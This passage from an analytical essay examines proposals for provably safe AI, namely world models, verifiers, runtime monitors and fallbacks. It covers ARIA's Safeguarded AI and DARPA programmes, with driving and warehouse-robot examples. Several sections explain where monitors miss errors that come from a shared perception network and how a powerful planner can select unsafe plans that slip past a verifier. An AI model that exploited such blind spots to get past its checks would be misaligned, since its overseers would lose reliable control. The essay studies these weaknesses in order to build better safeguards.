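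Some critics doubt that anyone can build such a model without allowing so many possibilities that nothing useful can be proved from it. This seems too pessimistic for braking and walking speeds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the geofenced drone both rely on limits of this kind, and the resulting rules are strict but usable.

The criticism is much stronger for perception. If the network reports the pedestrian at twice her true distance, as in the street example, the calculation starts from the wrong position and leaves out the collision, however generous its limits on braking and walking are. To make the model sound again, engineers have to include the network's possible errors in it. If those errors include missing a pedestrian, the car cannot drive at all, as with the perception contract for fog. Engineers can avoid this only by assuming that such misses are rare or impossible, which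 the proof does not show.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a more optimistic view of learned models. It argues that an AI system should learn a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction of it together, so that software can reason about the abstraction and detect deviations from the specification. As evidence that this is feasible, the paper cites methods for learning world models with a measurable abstraction error. Like the evidence for a perception contract, a measurement of that error applies only to the situations in which it was made.

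### Guarantees for short periods

Small errors in a world model add up over time, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a guarantee lasts. At the end of the period, the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. In another footnote, they calculate what an imperfect model implies. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved safety for n steps, the system is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

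(1 − ε)ⁿ.

(This holds if ε limits the risk at every step, given that the model has been right so far.)

With ten decisions per second and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.998% for two seconds and about 96.5% for an hour. Both figures reflect the same rate of risk, since an hour consists of 1,800 two-second periods and 0.99998 to the power of 1,800 is about 0.965. Dividing the hour into short periods helps only if new observations at the start of each period correct errors from the previous one.

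New observations often correct errors in the model's predictions. If a pedestrian walks in an unexpected direction, the next observation shows where she is, and the next proof starts from there. This works even if the car uses the same network throughout, provided the network detects her correctly. But if glare hides her from the network when one proof is made, it may well hide her when the next is made, and each new proof is then valid for a street without her in it.

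Short periods therefore make the system rely less on the model of movement and more on perception. A system that verifies its plan once an hour depends heavily on predicting what people will do, while one that verifies it every two seconds needs much less prediction but needs a correct state estimate 1,800 times an hour. If one estimate in 10,000 is dangerously wrong and the errors are independent, about 16% of hours contain at least one such error. This may be a good trade, since nobody can predict a pedestrian's movements an hour ahead, but it makes safety depend more on perception, which the proof doesn't cover.

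### Monitors and fallbacks

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if observations contradict the world model. The guarantee is conditional on the world model, and the monitor checks that condition. Some critics' objection that a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary is therefore weak.

Whether the monitor can detect a problem depends on where its data come from. Suppose the model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², but on an icy road they slow it by only 2 m/s². An accelerometer shows the difference immediately, without relying on the camera or the network, so the monitor can reduce the car's speed. A monitor can also detect a failed sensor or a vehicle that disappears for no reason.

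However, if the monitor gets its list of objects from the same network that missed a pedestrian, it won't detect the error, because the prediction and the report agree, as with the red cars in the scheme by Jha and colleagues. The monitor needs another source of evidence that doesn't fail for the same reason.

The fallback has to work without the network too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply disabling a car's controller in traffic would be unsafe, so the fallback must be able to bring the car to a safe state. On a motorway, that means finding the hard shoulder and a gap in the traffic, which again requires perception. A fallback that only brakes needs less information, but stopping isn't safe everywhere.

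The reply about monitors is therefore convincing for faults that show up in independent measurements. But monitors give no protection against errors in a shared network, which leaves only the guard designs with simple sensors.

### Assumptions in the open

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models more generally by arguing that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can read them and reject any that seem unjustified. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

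This answer doesn't depend on what the monitor can see. "The network detects every pedestrian within 40 m in daylight" is an assumption that an outsider can understand, test and dispute. A company that only reports millions of miles without a serious accident makes a similar assumption about its network without stating it. But the answer justifies the method, not the word "guaranteed". If every approach depends on the same unproved assumption about perception, stating it makes the claim more honest but doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold.

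They also argue that a dangerous AI system would itself need accurate predictions to carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because somebody who wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, perhaps in a situation chosen because it is easy to predict, while a safety guarantee has to cover every situation in which the system may act. The dangerous system's knowledge might also be in a form that no person or verifier could check.

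### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A powerful planner searches through many possible actions, which creates a problem that hardly appeared in the driving examples. For example, a warehouse robot's world model might contain only the people that its cameras detect. The cameras miss people in a badly lit aisle, so the model usually shows that aisle as empty. A planner looking for the fastest safe route will choose it more often than the well-lit aisles, where the model shows people in the way. The robot ends up driving where its perception is worst, although nobody intended this and every route passed verification.

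The effect grows with the amount of search. Suppose errors in the state estimate cause the verifier to approve one in every 100,000 unsafe plans. If an AI system considers a million unsafe plans, about ten will pass. If those plans also achieve the task faster than the safe ones, the system will select one of them. The measured error rate was accurate for ordinary plans, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that the plan the search returns is unsafe.

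Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an imperfect definition of harm may fail once a system optimises against it. They also warn that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so engineers should assume distribution shift will occur. Any bound on perception error must therefore hold wherever the planner could take the system. The taxiway monitor had a guarantee of this kind, but only because the aircraft's starting position and movements were known.

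### What the research programmes have built

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. ARIA said that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain. Nine teams were to prepare applications. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), describes two of the projects, which concerned automating business processes and coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

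The programme then changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the second phase of its machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA has since expanded its work on mathematical tools and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications. It now plans an open-source toolkit that it says fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work. The intended uses still include power grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

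There is already evidence that the approach works for software. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects (2026) cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme on secure software, as a real-world demonstration. A proof can confine a program's behaviour to its specification and so remove whole classes of weaknesses, rather than engineers having to patch them one by one. The verifier also receives the exact program, so no neural network has to recognise its input. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware, so some uncertainty about the physical world remains.

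Success in cybersecurity would therefore show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, which would help with the verifier and parts of the world model, but it would provide little evidence about perception. There seems to be no public demonstration yet of a Safeguarded AI gatekeeper controlling a safety-critical physical system, let alone one that relies on a neural network for perception. Dalrymple has become cautious about timing. He told *The Guardian* that complete guarantees of reliability may not arrive in time and that the realistic course is to control and limit the harm, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

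DARPA's ANSR programme is more closely related to perception, but it also seems not to have publicly demonstrated a guarantee from raw sensor data to action. Bloomfield and Rushby's report for the programme lists assurance for AI-based perception among four topics that still need research. In February 2026, DARPA launched another programme, CLARA, to combine machine learning and automated reasoning more tightly. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the agency thinks the usual method, adding reasoning components to a large language model, gives weak assurance. CLARA started with a call for proposals, so it is evidence of what DARPA considers unsolved.

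### Vision-language models as the front end

Perception networks have changed since the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues appeared. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can describe a scene in far more detail than a detector with a fixed list of labels. For example, it may report that a person is about to step off the kerb or that a tree is lying across the road. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose using vision-language models to build symbolic world models, which list the objects in a scene, their properties and the relations between them. Planning and verification software would then use this list.

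They don't ask anyone to trust the list. Noise, hidden objects and distribution shift affect the symbols as well as the images, so Zheng and colleagues treat a symbolic world model as a boundary at which to check the system and not as "unquestionable ground truth". Their agenda places several requirements on this boundary:

- A report of a pedestrian should include the evidence for it, the place and time for which it is valid, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions in which the model is reliable.
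- A contract should state what perception needs, such as adequate sensor quality, and what properties its output should have.
- If these conditions don't hold or the uncertainty is too great, perception should report "unknown" instead of guessing.
- A monitor should be able to hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

Zheng and colleagues say that the contracts are not formal guarantees by themselves. They suggest filling them in with statistical bounds like those Waite and colleagues calculated for Mountain Car. They thus accept most of the sceptic's argument and organise the available evidence around it.

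The "unknown" output helps when the network's estimate of its own uncertainty is high. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one encounter in 10,000 and outputs "unknown" in 90% of those cases. If the car then slows down safely, one encounter in 100,000 remains dangerous. In the remaining cases, the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so a monitor that relies on the network's own uncertainty estimate will not catch them. Engineers also have to measure the 90% figure, which may be lower in conditions that were absent from the training data.

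A network with a tenth as many errors would be safer, lowering the earlier bound on harm almost tenfold. But almost all of that bound would still be a measured number, and confirming it would take ten times as many independent encounters. The sceptic's argument therefore applies to the better network too.

However, better perception can determine whether a proof is useful. If a network may overestimate distances by 20 m, a car that allows for this error is too slow for most traffic. If the limit is 2 m, the car can drive normally under the same theorem. A wider vocabulary also makes it less likely that the world model has no symbol for an object in the road. Hybrid designs benefit from both improvements, but someone still has to establish the 2 m limit by measurement.

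*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observations can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. If a vision-language model records a person lying on the road as a bag, later steps may treat the bag as fact. The error then affects many decisions, but testing the network on separate images would count it only once.

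The argument itself would change if the network supplied evidence that a much simpler program could check, as in Certified Control. A vision-language model might be good at finding such evidence, such as the lidar points that show a lane to be empty. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar principle, that foundation models should assist and their output should be checked independently wherever somebody can specify correctness. They also want these models to draft the contracts and look for missing assumptions, and they require checks on the drafts, including a comparison with the system's behaviour in practice. That comparison needs observations from a source other than the model that wrote the draft. If one vision-language model describes the street, drafts the contract and provides the data for checking it, a kind of pedestrian that it cannot recognise will be missing from all three.
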